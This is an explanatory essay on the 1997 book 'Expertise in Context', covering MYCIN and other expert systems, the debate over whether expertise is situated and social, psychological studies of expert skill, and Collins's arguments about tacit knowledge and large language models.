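# "Expertise in Context" (1997): Feltovich, Ford and Hoffman's book on human and machine expertise

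## What is "Expertise in Context", and what was it responding to?

*Expertise in Context: Human and Machine* is a collection of twenty-three essays about what makes someone an expert and whether a computer program can be one. Paul Feltovich, Kenneth Ford and Robert Hoffman edited it, and AAAI Press and MIT Press published it in April 1997. The book is known mostly for the idea that an expert's skill depends on the situation and the community in which the expert works, so nobody can extract it from one person and store it as a list of rules.

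*Expertise in Context* (1997) was a response to expert systems, which AI researchers had been building since the 1970s. These programs give specialist advice by applying rules or models drawn from human experts. MIT Press begins its description of the book with these programs, then asks, "But what is expertise?" One of the best-documented expert systems is MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University. William Clancey, who wrote a chapter for the book, had worked on it.

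### MYCIN and its rules

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began MYCIN in 1972 as a program to advise on infections. They chose the subject partly because doctors were prescribing antibiotics badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book on the project, cites a study of a 500-bed community hospital in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antibiotics. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Hospitals could not always reach a specialist in infectious disease, and the team hoped that a program could stand in for one.

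MYCIN had two main parts: a knowledge base of facts and rules about infections, and an inference engine (a general procedure for applying rules). Because the two were separate, the team could add a medical rule without rewriting the rest of the program. Each rule had the form "if these things are true, then conclude that". *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity*, Clancey's (1997) chapter for the book, gives a shortened example: if there is evidence of bacterial meningitis and the patient is an alcoholic, then treatment should cover diplococcus, a bacterium that commonly lives in the mouth and throat.

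The rule inside the program was a little longer. Clancey and Letsinger list its five conditions in *NEOMYCIN*: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, the only evidence is circumstantial (no laboratory culture shows the organism), the patient is at least 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but the program recorded neither that purpose nor the medical reason for the rule. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that alcoholics tend to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria into the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak.

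The conditions in a rule like this only partly support its conclusion, so the doctors gave the rule a number, called a certainty factor, for how strong that support was. When several rules pointed to the same organism, the program combined their certainty factors.

MYCIN mostly reached conclusions by working backwards from a goal. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the goal was to find the organism behind a patient's meningitis. One relevant rule covers patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. It gives a certainty of 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.2 to another bacterium, *Klebsiella*. To apply this rule, the program had to establish whether the patient was taking corticosteroids. A second rule states that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them, and a third that a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone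 whose defences are weakened for any reason) is not immunosuppressed. The program therefore prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a compromised host, and the doctor typed "no". From this the program concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and so was not taking corticosteroids, which meant that the rule about *E. coli* did not apply.

Instead of answering, the doctor could type "why", and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "why" again brought up the next rule in the chain.

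### A good score and an empty ward

The best-known test of MYCIN appeared in September 1979 as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the design. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records and made sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. With the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

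Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that a computer had written some of them. Each specialist first wrote a treatment of their own and then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" or "equivalent" ratings, of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of eight evaluators, of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
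|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, though it led the best Stanford specialist by two ratings out of eighty. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that is not very surprising when one was a student who scored 30%, and it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Yu and colleagues conclude more mildly that MYCIN compared favourably with the specialists, which seems right. They name the small number of cases as the study's main weakness.

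The scores were low all round. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin. Four of the evaluators had prescribed penicillin themselves, and the other four wanted a second drug with it, so the expert opinion used as the standard for the whole exercise was evenly divided here.

The test also took for granted that someone had already examined these patients, suspected an infection and chosen what to put in the summary. Clancey and Letsinger point out that MYCIN could check whether the evidence fitted meningitis but lacked the knowledge to suggest meningitis in the first place, so the user had to do that.

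No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, and the team had stopped developing it by the time the 1979 results came out. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the team's book, gives the reasons. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that were stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a session could take thirty minutes to an hour. Two of the team's infection specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to get, and the computer scientists had lost interest in a design whose flaws they now understood. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the rules out of date.

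Almost all of these obstacles came from the clinic around the program, people's habits and the work of maintaining its knowledge, rather than from the quality of its advice. The team recognized this and studied how information moved through the clinic before designing their next program, for cancer treatment. They also cut the doctor's time at the terminal to between five and seven minutes.

### More rules of the same kind

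MYCIN and hundreds of later programs rested on an assumption about human experts. MYCIN's builders knew that a physician knew more than the program did, but, as Clancey recalls, "we assumed his or her knowledge simply consisted of more rules." If that is true, one can improve the program by going back to the expert for the remaining rules, which is straightforward but laborious.

Building expert systems from what experts can tell you is called knowledge engineering. The hard part turned out to be knowledge acquisition, which means drawing out an expert's knowledge and putting it into a form that a program can use. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, calls it "the critical bottleneck". Experts' first attempts at rules were often too general, and experts corrected them much more easily when looking at a particular case that had gone wrong than when thinking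 in the abstract. The MYCIN team had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts, so they put one person (a "czar") in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Their attempts to let experts enter knowledge without an engineer mostly failed. When Clancey asked physicians to justify the rules for teaching purposes, he found that they very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct.

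Businesses ran into the same trouble, although they also had a real success. In 1978 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University began a joint project on R1, later called XCON, a program that checked customers' orders and worked out how the parts of a computer should fit together. By 1986 it was handling over 97% of orders for one family of machines, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). This took more than fifty person-years after the first prototype, as the program grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500. Some of the new rules covered new products, but the largest share, a little under 40%, made major refinements to what the program already contained. Maintenance remained expensive, but it was well worth it to the company.

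Bobrow and colleagues also describe a Xerox project on the paper-handling parts of copiers, where the engineers' knowledge was spread among so many people that there was no single expert to interview. Some engineers could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would meet the requirements. Others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs.

Despite this, enthusiasm remained high in the mid-1980s. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) recalls that a first workshop on knowledge acquisition in 1986, planned for about forty specialists, drew about 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. A 1985 forecast put sales of AI products at around $700 million that year and over $4 billion in 1990. The industry did not grow as forecast. By Gaines's count of a university library's holdings, the number of new books with "expert systems" in the title fell after 1992.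 Many of the companies disappeared.

Gaines gives examples of expert systems that did what their makers promised, including one at a drug company's fermentation plant that saved its human expert forty hours a month. Rule-based methods also became part of ordinary business software, where people no longer called them AI. But the hope that a program could gain all of an expert's competence by extracting more and more rules looked much weaker in 1993 than in 1985.

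### Seaside, May 1993

The book grew out of the Third International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition, held on 13–15 May 1993 in Seaside, a small planned town on the Florida coast. Robert Hoffman and Eric Dietrich (1994), in their *Workshop Report*, recall "heated, yet friendly debates" on a rooftop above the beach. The keynote speakers were the sociologist Harry Collins, Clancey, Ford together with the psychologist Neil Agnew, and two researchers on thinking and learning, Vimla Patel and Michelene Chi. The organisers deliberately mixed the sessions, so a psychologist's experiment might be presented alongside a paper on logic and an account of a working expert system. Some psychologists struggled to follow the logic, and some philosophers did not understand why psychologists spent so long on their methods. The studies covered medical diagnosis, athletic coaching, electronics debugging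 and the reading of satellite images, as well as the usual topics of chess and physics problems.

People disagreed about whether a computer could have expertise, and whether a program that performs like an expert also explains how the expert thinks. Agnew and Ford opened by arguing that expertise is partly something a society confers on people, and Clancey attacked the picture of knowledge as a thing that people store and retrieve. Hoffman and Dietrich were only half persuaded. They thought Clancey's attack to some extent lampooned a view that few psychologists had held, and that it was "no bombshell" for the psychologists in the room. But they granted that research on expert thinking had not yet had to deal with the social setting of that thinking, and that a lot of useful work could be done there.

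### The editors and the volume

The three editors came from different fields. Feltovich, a professor of medical education and psychiatry at Southern Illinois University School of Medicine, studied how doctors reach a diagnosis. Clancey and Letsinger drew on that research when they reorganised MYCIN's knowledge for teaching. Ford was a computer scientist at the University of West Florida, which co-sponsored the workshop, and later led the research institute IHMC. Hoffman was an experimental psychologist at Adelphi University at the time of the workshop report. He had studied how people understand metaphor before turning to methods for eliciting experts' knowledge and to the skills of people who interpret satellite images.

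The book kept the workshop's theme and many of its participants. All the keynote speakers except Chi, five of the six, are among the forty-one contributors MIT Press lists. Clancey's chapter even uses the town of Seaside as its main example. Other contributors were already known for other work: K. Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness for the psychology of expert performance, Robert Sternberg for the study of intelligence, Henry Kyburg for the philosophy of probability, and Marvin Minsky as a founder of AI. The book's subjects include how expertise differs from mere knowledge, how to assess it, and how an individual's expertise relates to that of a group. Sreerama Murthy (1998) reviewed the volume for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, a journal read by people who built expert systems.

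The book has many contributors and a shared theme, but no single thesis. "Context" meant a community's customs to some contributors and the details of a task to others, and they disagreed about how much of the older view of the mind to abandon. Ford, one of the book's editors, had argued alongside Agnew and the AI researcher Patrick Hayes that only people in expert systems research mistook written rules for knowledge itself. Clancey replies to all three by name, giving examples of the same mistake from cognitive psychology.

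## In what sense did its authors call expertise situated and social?

Calling expertise social can mean at least three things, and the contributors to *Expertise in Context* did not all mean the same one. It can mean that other people decide who counts as an expert. It can mean that experts form their knowledge while working among other people, so an interviewer cannot simply collect it as ready-made descriptions. Or it can mean that knowledge belongs to the community and is not in anyone's head.

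None of these claims implies the others. A society might select its experts, for example, and those experts might still hold their knowledge as rules. Ford argued that society selects its experts, but he also defended the view that their knowledge is in their heads.

### Who counts as an expert

Ford wrote his chapter for the book with Agnew and Hayes. Its title asks whether expertise is "personally constructed, socially selected and reality relevant". Behind the title are three premises with which Agnew and Ford had opened the 1993 workshop. First, expertise is partly socially selected, through rites of passage and professional, economic and political pressures, so a person is always an expert relative to some context. Second, knowledge acquisition partly constructs the knowledge it is supposed to collect. Third, a knowledge engineer models an expert's knowledge. On this view, the engineer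 and the expert build an expert system together rather than copying what was in the expert's head.

"Personally constructed" comes from the psychologist George Kelly, whose work Ford used for years. Kelly thought that people can interpret any event in many ways. *Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) stresses that some interpretations are still better than others, because they predict future events better.

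Kelly also devised an interview technique, which Ford and colleagues tried on a physician who diagnosed abnormal movement of the heart wall. The interviewer names three conditions and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. The physician might answer that a normal heart and one kind of heart muscle disease show no "blue finger", while a heart with a poor blood supply does. The physician then rates every condition on every such contrast, and the ratings form a table called a repertory grid. The blue finger was the key diagnostic sign, but the physician did not mention it until he had completed a grid.

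So the physician did more in the interview than repeat knowledge already put into words. But it is hard to tell from this whether the physician constructed some knowledge during the interview or had relied on the blue finger for years and only then found words for it. The second possibility is a weaker claim than "construction" suggests, but it would still make it hard to collect rules by asking experts for them.

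Agnew, Ford and Hayes call expertise "socially selected" because they think of experts less as people with a rare mental ability, or with more true knowledge than their colleagues, than as people "selected by a constituency willing to attribute expertise to them". Their chapter's minimum criterion for being an expert, quoted in Quast's *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (2018), is that "at least one reasonably large group of people" considers you one. The constituency can use many criteria, only some of which concern knowledge.

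The way people use the word "expert" gives this some support. Quast notes that a CV can list four years as an expert on gender equality at the United Nations. Presumably the person's skill did not begin and end with the contract, so "expert" here must refer to a role. People can also say, without contradicting themselves, that none of the experts invited to a meeting knew anything about the subject.

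An obvious objection is that this criterion would count a quack with enough loyal patients as an expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses the term "reputational experts" for people who are accepted as experts but lack the competence. Jamie Carlin Watson warns in *Expertise and Society* that if reputation is enough, competing groups can each create their own experts, with no objective standard to choose between them. Miranda Vilchis, in *Expertise Explained*, likewise lists frauds and contradictions among the results of a purely social view. The criterion also has the odd result that a Cassandra, who is always right but never believed, would not be an expert.

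Agnew, Ford and Hayes were not relativists, and the third phrase in their title, "reality-relevant", answers the objection that a quack with a constituency would count as an expert. In another article they call reality "the hidden-hand editor", because individual scientists may be vain or partisan, but over time the world gets a chance to correct what scientists collectively believe. A quack's claims fail that test. Having a constituency is also only a minimum criterion, so meeting it need not make anyone an expert in the full sense.

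This answers the charge of relativism, but it gives social selection a smaller role than the chapter's language suggests, since on this account competence, not the constituency, separates the doctor from the quack. This correction can also be very slow. A plumber whose joints leak will hear about it within days, but many illnesses clear up by themselves, so a doctor with a useless remedy can keep a good reputation for years. Often the only practical check on an expert is the opinion of other experts, who may disagree with one another, as they did in the evaluation of MYCIN.

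In an example from Quast, Kobe has a spotless record as a translator from Swahili into English, but he secretly passes all the work to freelancers because he cannot do it himself. The translations are excellent and his clients are happy, so he would pass a test based only on reputation and results. Most people would still deny that he is an expert translator, and such a test cannot explain why.

Quast's own solution is to require that an expert have the role, the ability to fill it, and suitable conduct. Suppose you inherit a wine cellar and hire an expert to value it. The expert offers to buy the lot for much less than you expected and will not explain the figure. Even if the price is right, Quast thinks you may stop treating them as an expert, because experts owe their clients an account of what they do. It is debatable whether someone who refuses to explain stops being an expert or only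 loses their clients' trust. But combining role and ability seems right, and it is probably the most defensible way to read Agnew, Ford and Hayes too. On that reading, people come to hold the position of expert through selection, but whether they should hold it depends on their competence.

Harry Collins, the sociologist who also contributed to the book, later defined expertise differently. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) describes an expert as someone who has absorbed the ways of an expert community from its members, mostly without putting them into words. Public reputation doesn't count, so a popular impostor who never learned the trade is not an expert. Experts also don't have to be right, so a trained alchemist was an expert in alchemy, and two physicists who flatly disagree can both be experts in physics. This definition helps a sociologist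 who has to study a dispute before anyone knows who will win it, but it is less useful to a patient who mostly wants to know whether the treatment works.

### What the builders of Seaside knew

Clancey is more interested in what an expert knows than in who gets the title of expert. His chapter depends on distinguishing concepts, descriptions and activities. Concepts are what people know, and many of them are not verbal, such as a sense of timing, of how a scene should look, or of whose job something is. Descriptions are what people write down or draw to consult later, such as blueprints, policies and the rules in an expert system. Activities are the larger undertakings within which people do particular tasks, and each activity has its own norms about time, place and behaviour. In Clancey's view, the builders of expert systems mistook descriptions for concepts and reduced activities to tasks.

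Clancey's example of an activity is a man alone in a hotel room, reading a journal article. A cognitive scientist would say that the man's task is to understand a text. But he is also on a business trip and has thirty minutes before he must drive to a client's office, which affects what he looks for in the article, how he is dressed and whether he can take a bath. His activity is social even though he is alone. Clancey uses "situated" to mean that people act from within a role in a community, and that their idea of this role shapes what they notice, not just that they act in a physical place.

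The chapter's main case is Seaside, the town where the workshop met. Its planners wanted about 80 acres of beachfront to look like an older Southern town, so they wrote a building code. The code alone did not determine what to build. It required certain protection against wind and rain, but the available wood was a pine weaker than the oak of the Carolinas. Builders had to adapt the rules for a Victorian house to the Florida climate. People changed the paths to suit barefoot walks to the beach. A row of six honeymoon cottages was planned, while the many sea captains' houses reflected the owners' taste. Neighbours who decided separately often produced harmonious streets.

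Clancey also points out that the old Southern towns had no such code. Their builders improvised, and Seaside's planners later wrote down patterns they saw in the results. The code therefore came between two periods of building and did not strictly describe either. People in Seaside consulted it to find out what to do, but just as often the carpenters, homeowners, town council and county inspector had to negotiate what to do about the code itself. Much of their expertise lay in these negotiations. Clancey quotes, at second hand, a writer who said that we can teach people how to build ships but not how to work out which ships to build.

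Clancey thinks that people follow plans and improvise at the same time, rather than alternating between the two. Someone rafting down a river may have a plan for the next bend, but the water is higher than last season and the deep holes have moved, so even following the plan means working out again what it requires. A town changes more slowly than a river, but he sees the same relation between plans and actions in both.

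Clancey chose Seaside as an illustration because it suits his case, and he did not test anything. The example makes it very plausible that a program containing the whole building code would lack much of what the people of Seaside knew, but it does not show that nobody could write down the rest. Clancey believes that more writing would not be enough, because people would have to interpret the new descriptions too, and no set of descriptions fully determines how to interpret them. He may be right, but this is a claim about how minds work, which an example about one town cannot settle.

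The argument is stronger when Clancey applies it to MYCIN, his own former project. He writes that a group of caregivers at a clinic commonly consists of three physicians, a physician's assistant and four nurses of different kinds, whereas MYCIN's rules modelled an infectious-disease specialist at a large referral hospital. The team rarely thought about whose knowledge it was, because they regarded the rules simply as "medical knowledge", true for everybody. In 1975 they worried that physicians might disagree over the contents of the knowledge base, but it did not occur to them that a nurse and a physician might need different things from a program. They modelled the interview, diagnosis and prescription, but left out the physical examination, the lost charts and the phone calls to specialists about doses.

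This is a point about design that one can accept without any theory of the mind, and Clancey draws practical advice from it. A traditional knowledge engineer asked to help Seaside would have encoded the town plan and built a tool to enforce it. Clancey would first ask who interprets the plan with whom, and how people can question or change it. In a clinic, seven people may be working from five different scripts, depending on their professions, and they need software that suits their different roles and helps them talk to each other.

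Clancey describes one system of this kind, which Charles Kukla and colleagues designed for a Monsanto chemical plant. They studied what people at the plant wanted to show each other when they discussed quality, scheduling or a fault. Then they built several tools for different roles and topics, with past data, live video and instrument readings. They concentrated on unexpected, expensive problems whose handling was hard to automate. The approach sounds sensible, but Clancey gives no figures on whether the plant ran better afterwards.

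### The plumber in the kitchen

Agnew, Ford and Hayes agreed with much of this but objected to the further claim that knowledge is not in the head. In 1994 they published *On Babies and Bathwater* in *AI Magazine*, with Hayes as first author. It is a fable about two nannies who endanger the babies in their care. Situated Nanny wants to throw out Representation Baby, which stands for the idea that people think about the world largely by manipulating internal representations of it. Radical Social Constructivist Nanny threatens Science Baby.

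Their best-known argument is about where knowledge is located. In it, a plumber is in a kitchen with a customer who knows nothing about plumbing. While he is there, someone who asks about hot-water cylinders can get an answer. Once he leaves, nobody in the kitchen can answer, so the knowledge must go with him, "much as his kidneys and his toenails do". They find further evidence in memory, which a bang on the head can damage but a stubbed toe cannot.

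Hayes, Ford and Agnew are quite sympathetic to the idea that society may have a part in what the plumber's thoughts mean. Suppose the plumber has forgotten the flux, knows that a soldered joint may therefore be unreliable, and considers a compression fitting despite the extra cost. A full account of what "flux" and "joint" mean might have to mention the community of plumbers. But Hayes, Ford and Agnew hold that whatever the plumber uses to think about joints is inside the plumber, not in the kitchen.

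Hayes, Ford and Agnew explain the disagreement mostly as a misunderstanding, which they call the "textual fallacy". They say that Clancey and others assume a representation must be like a text or a picture, something a person consciously looks at or says silently. Cognitive scientists use the word far more broadly. An internal representation may be unconscious, it may serve perception or a physical skill, and it may depend on categories that come from a person's society. Hayes, Ford and Agnew also accept that people plan less than traditional AI supposed. For example, a driver can reach the airport from downtown San Francisco by getting into the left lane of Highway 101 and staying there. They think such cases help show which information a person needs to represent, but see no reason in them to stop talking about representation.

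Hayes, Ford and Agnew's treatment of radical social constructivism is shorter and angrier. They quote Collins's 1981 statement that the natural world has "a small or nonexistent role" in the construction of scientific knowledge. They ask what a sociologist's own beliefs about scientists could then be based on, if not observation of the natural world, which includes scientists. In his 2018 paper, Collins presents the principle as a way to avoid circular reasoning. He argues that saying scientists believe something because it is true only means that they believe it because we believe it too, so a sociologist should leave truth out when explaining how a belief arose. He adds that it is unimportant whether one takes this as a philosophical position or just as a method. The difference seems to matter a lot here, because the principle is harmless as a method, and the objection applies only if it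 is a claim about what actually shapes scientific belief.

They are less fair to the anthropologist Jean Lave. She had written that building standards of good thinking out of "scientific" bodies of knowledge is "a cultural act", which they took as an attack on science. Clancey replies that she was writing about researchers who used school algebra to judge grocery shoppers. A shopper may do badly on a mathematics test and still be able to compare two packages in the shop, so one can call the test the wrong measure of the shopper without criticizing algebra.

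Clancey writes in his chapter that situated action "is not action without internal representations". He says his claim is about what kind of process representing is. He denies that human concepts are the same sort of thing as the networks of words in a cognitive model, and that the brain stores and retrieves such networks. To show that serious people did hold the view he rejects, he quotes the developers of Soar, a well-known computer model of the mind, who wrote that its rules provide for "the explicit storage of knowledge".

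This was not much of a retreat. In *Situated Action* (1993), the paper that Hayes, Ford and Agnew had attacked, Clancey had already said that representing can occur within the brain, for example when someone visualises a thing. His main complaint there was that researchers confuse the symbols people read and write with whatever goes on in their neurons. A biologist can read a strand of DNA as a code even though the organism that carries it does not read it. But Clancey also wrote that psychology must "take away" the memory of stored representations, so it is easy to see why his critics thought he was denying that representing occurs in the brain.

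So Clancey did not claim that there is nothing in the plumber's head, and the kitchen example does not refute him. The example shows where the knowledge is but not what form it has, and he can agree that the plumber leaves with it. A swimmer also leaves the pool still able to swim, but that does not establish whether the ability consists of stored symbols. The two sides even agree about knowledge engineering. Clancey describes knowledge acquisition as creating representations and formulating models for the first time, which is nearly what Agnew and Ford told the workshop.

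The remaining dispute is whether unconscious thinking works by operating on stored symbols, as a program does. Hayes, Ford and Agnew say it does. They argue that this explains how a physical thing can think and that experiments have largely confirmed its predictions, though they do not list any. Their broad definition of representation lets them avoid the textual fallacy, but the more things count as representations, the less one learns from hearing that the brain has them. Clancey had complained in 1993 about a sense of "symbol system" wide enough to cover vending machines, cats and people.

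But his alternative was no better supported. He proposed that brain structures form anew during each action, like a car whose engine parts rearrange themselves on a steeper hill. He called his account a highly simplified set of hypotheses, and in the chapter he concedes that conceptualising is "still poorly understood" and that engineers had not yet built such a mechanism.

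## Does the evidence show that expertise cannot be captured in a machine?

Someone who says that a machine cannot have expertise may mean that an interviewer cannot extract an expert's knowledge as a set of rules. The MYCIN team's trouble with knowledge acquisition is evidence for that. Or the person may be making the much stronger claim that no machine can acquire expertise by any method. Most of the evidence available in 1997 bears only on the first claim, because expert systems got their knowledge from interviews.

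### Chessboards and failing hearts

The psychologists who wrote for *Expertise in Context* drew on several decades of laboratory work. In *Studies of Expertise from Psychological Perspectives*, Feltovich, Prietula and Ericsson trace part of this work to Adriaan de Groot, who in the 1940s asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

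The study tested only three players, but its main result has held up, although later studies found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. The master's memory depended on context in the sense that it worked well only for the kind of position that comes up in games, but it did not depend on other people being there. The usual explanation is that masters have learned to recognise small groups of pieces, with estimates ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 groups. An interviewer could not realistically collect that many, especially as players have no names for most of them.

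In 1981, Michelene Chi, Feltovich and Robert Glaser gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics PhD students, who served as the experts, and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course. Each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates tended to put spring problems in one group and inclined-plane problems in another. The PhD students grouped problems that called for the same law, such as conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and another an inclined plane.

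The undergraduates had attended similar lectures and could have recited the same laws, but they were worse at seeing which law applied to a problem. This helps explain why expert systems were so laborious to build, since it is easy to write down what to do when conservation of energy applies but much harder to write down how to tell that it does. The laws are shared knowledge in the physics community, but recognising when to use one looks like an individual skill that takes practice.

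Feltovich, Rand Spiro and Richard Coulson studied how experts get things wrong. They examined how medical students understood difficult ideas such as heart failure. A failing heart pumps weakly mainly because of faults in the processes that activate the muscle and supply it with energy, and its swelling is largely a result. Many students thought instead that the swelling caused the weakness by overstretching the muscle fibres, which sounds reasonable because a single fibre in a laboratory does pull less strongly when overstretched. The three researchers thought that people habitually simplify in this way, treating a changing process as a fixed state or interacting parts as separate ones, and then find arguments to protect the simple version.

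Their chapter in the book applies this to experts who have to cope with complexity and change. It supports the view that a rule which is true in one setting can mislead in another. It gives less support to the idea that expertise comes from belonging to a community, because teachers and textbooks had helped to spread the mistake about the heart. A knowledge engineer who interviewed a doctor with this mistaken belief would have put it into the program.

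Ericsson and Charness put more weight on what individuals do to improve. Ericsson's best-known study, with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer in 1993, compared three groups of ten violin students in Berlin. By the age of 18, the best group had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the second group for about 5,300, and the future music teachers for about 3,400. The students estimated these hours from memory. When Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study in 2019, the best group had practised no more than the second group. So practice matters a lot, but it probably doesn't explain who reaches the very top.

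None of these experiments shows that a machine could not do the same things. A skill that people build up through thousands of attempts with feedback seems promising for a machine, which can also make thousands of attempts. And a machine may not need the human skill at all. In May 1997, a month after the book came out, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second, which is very different from what Chase and Simon's master did.

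### What a machine was supposed to lack

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) restates an objection he had been making since the 1980s, that expert systems did not belong to a community. Their builders tried to describe a social group's knowledge from outside, whereas members act on it from inside and know when it is all right to break a rule. Written rules also go out of date as the group changes.

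Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of tacit knowledge from the early days of a type of gas laser. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential because a long lead has too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current). People could learn the trick before anyone understood it, but physicists later understood it and wrote it down, so this knowledge did not have to stay tacit. Collins and Thorne accept that, and add that new tacit knowledge keeps arriving as a science advances.

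In *Negative Expertise* (1994), a journal article that became his chapter in the book, Minsky argues that much of an expert's competence consists of knowing what not to do, and even what not to think about. Someone who decides to leave a room, for example, does not consider jumping out of the window. Expert systems consisted almost entirely of positive rules ("if X happens, do Y"), and it is hard to see how an engineer could collect the negative ones. Negative rules never show in behaviour, and experts cannot report them because the process that suppresses bad ideas is unconscious. Minsky credits Agnew with pointing out this difficulty for knowledge engineers.

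This is a strong argument against relying on interviews, but Minsky did not think it ruled out machine expertise. He suggested building a mind in two parts, the second of which would watch the first and stop it when it repeated itself or got lost in detail. He had little hope for large, uniform neural networks, which he expected to accumulate too many connections and become unstable. That was a bad forecast, as the language models of 2026 are very large neural networks. A program that learns chess by playing against itself avoids the problem he described. It doesn't need a master to report which moves are not worth considering, because it can learn this by trying them and losing. Learning by trial and error is much harder in medicine, where the mistakes would hurt patients.

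Others thought that expert systems needed better design. Shadbolt and O'Hara (1997), in *Model-based expert systems and the explanation of expertise*, discussed programs built around an explicit model of the task, and O'Hara and Shadbolt (1997), in *Interpreting generic structures*, discussed the parts of such models that engineers can reuse. An engineer using this approach starts with an outline of the task and asks the expert for the knowledge each step needs, instead of just asking for one rule after another. Diagnosing a person's illness or a photocopier's fault, for example, usually involves collecting symptoms, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence that would distinguish between them.

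This seems a real improvement on MYCIN, whose rules mixed medical facts with unexplained devices for controlling the conversation. It makes interviews more productive and the program easier to explain and repair. But somebody still has to put the knowledge into words, so the approach does little to capture the unconscious suppression Minsky describes or the unwritten customs Collins describes.

### Machines that learn from text

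Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, without anyone having to interview an expert, and companies then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Collins accepts that this changes his argument. He describes these models as much closer to human socialisation than expert systems were, because they pick up language from its users and can, in principle, keep up as it changes.

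Collins's own theory gives him a reason to take them seriously. He holds that an outsider who is sufficiently immersed in a community's talk can become indistinguishable from a member in conversation. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins, a sociologist, twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as if he were one of them. If he could learn that much through talk, it is fair to ask how much a machine could learn from text.

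Collins answers that the models skip the early stage of learning and are trained on too wide a range of text. A child learns in a small, trusted group that always calls the same thing by the same name, and Collins speculates that a sense of truth comes from this. A research scientist later joins another small group that is careful about whom it listens to. A language model, by contrast, gets the whole internet at once. Collins thinks that even a conscious newborn who could somehow read would form no stable picture of the world if it began that way. But he no longer rules out a machine that learns speech and recognises objects within something like a family, and says only that it is hard to see how any other approach could work.

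His main example of what such small groups know comes from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent several physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and none of them chose to pursue it. He and Thorne list eight reasons, including that the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, that the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and that attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date". Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

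They did not run the obvious test, which was to give the paper to a language model and ask whether it was worth reading. A program that can search the literature also seems well able to identify some of the eight reasons, such as an author's thin record.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set their version "after the apocalypse", when a goat might be worth more than a car, in which case the contestant should stick. All 20 models gave switching as the answer, with no mention that the goat might be the better prize. All ten people whose answers they counted did mention it.

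The contrast is striking, but the human sample is small, and Collins and Thorne discarded four other replies. Two of those gave an answer with no explanation, as someone who had not thought about the goat might well do. Collins and Thorne also predict that models will solve the puzzle within a year or two, because people will have discussed it in writing by then. This makes their theory hard to test, since a model's failure supports it and they can attribute a later success to the written discussion.

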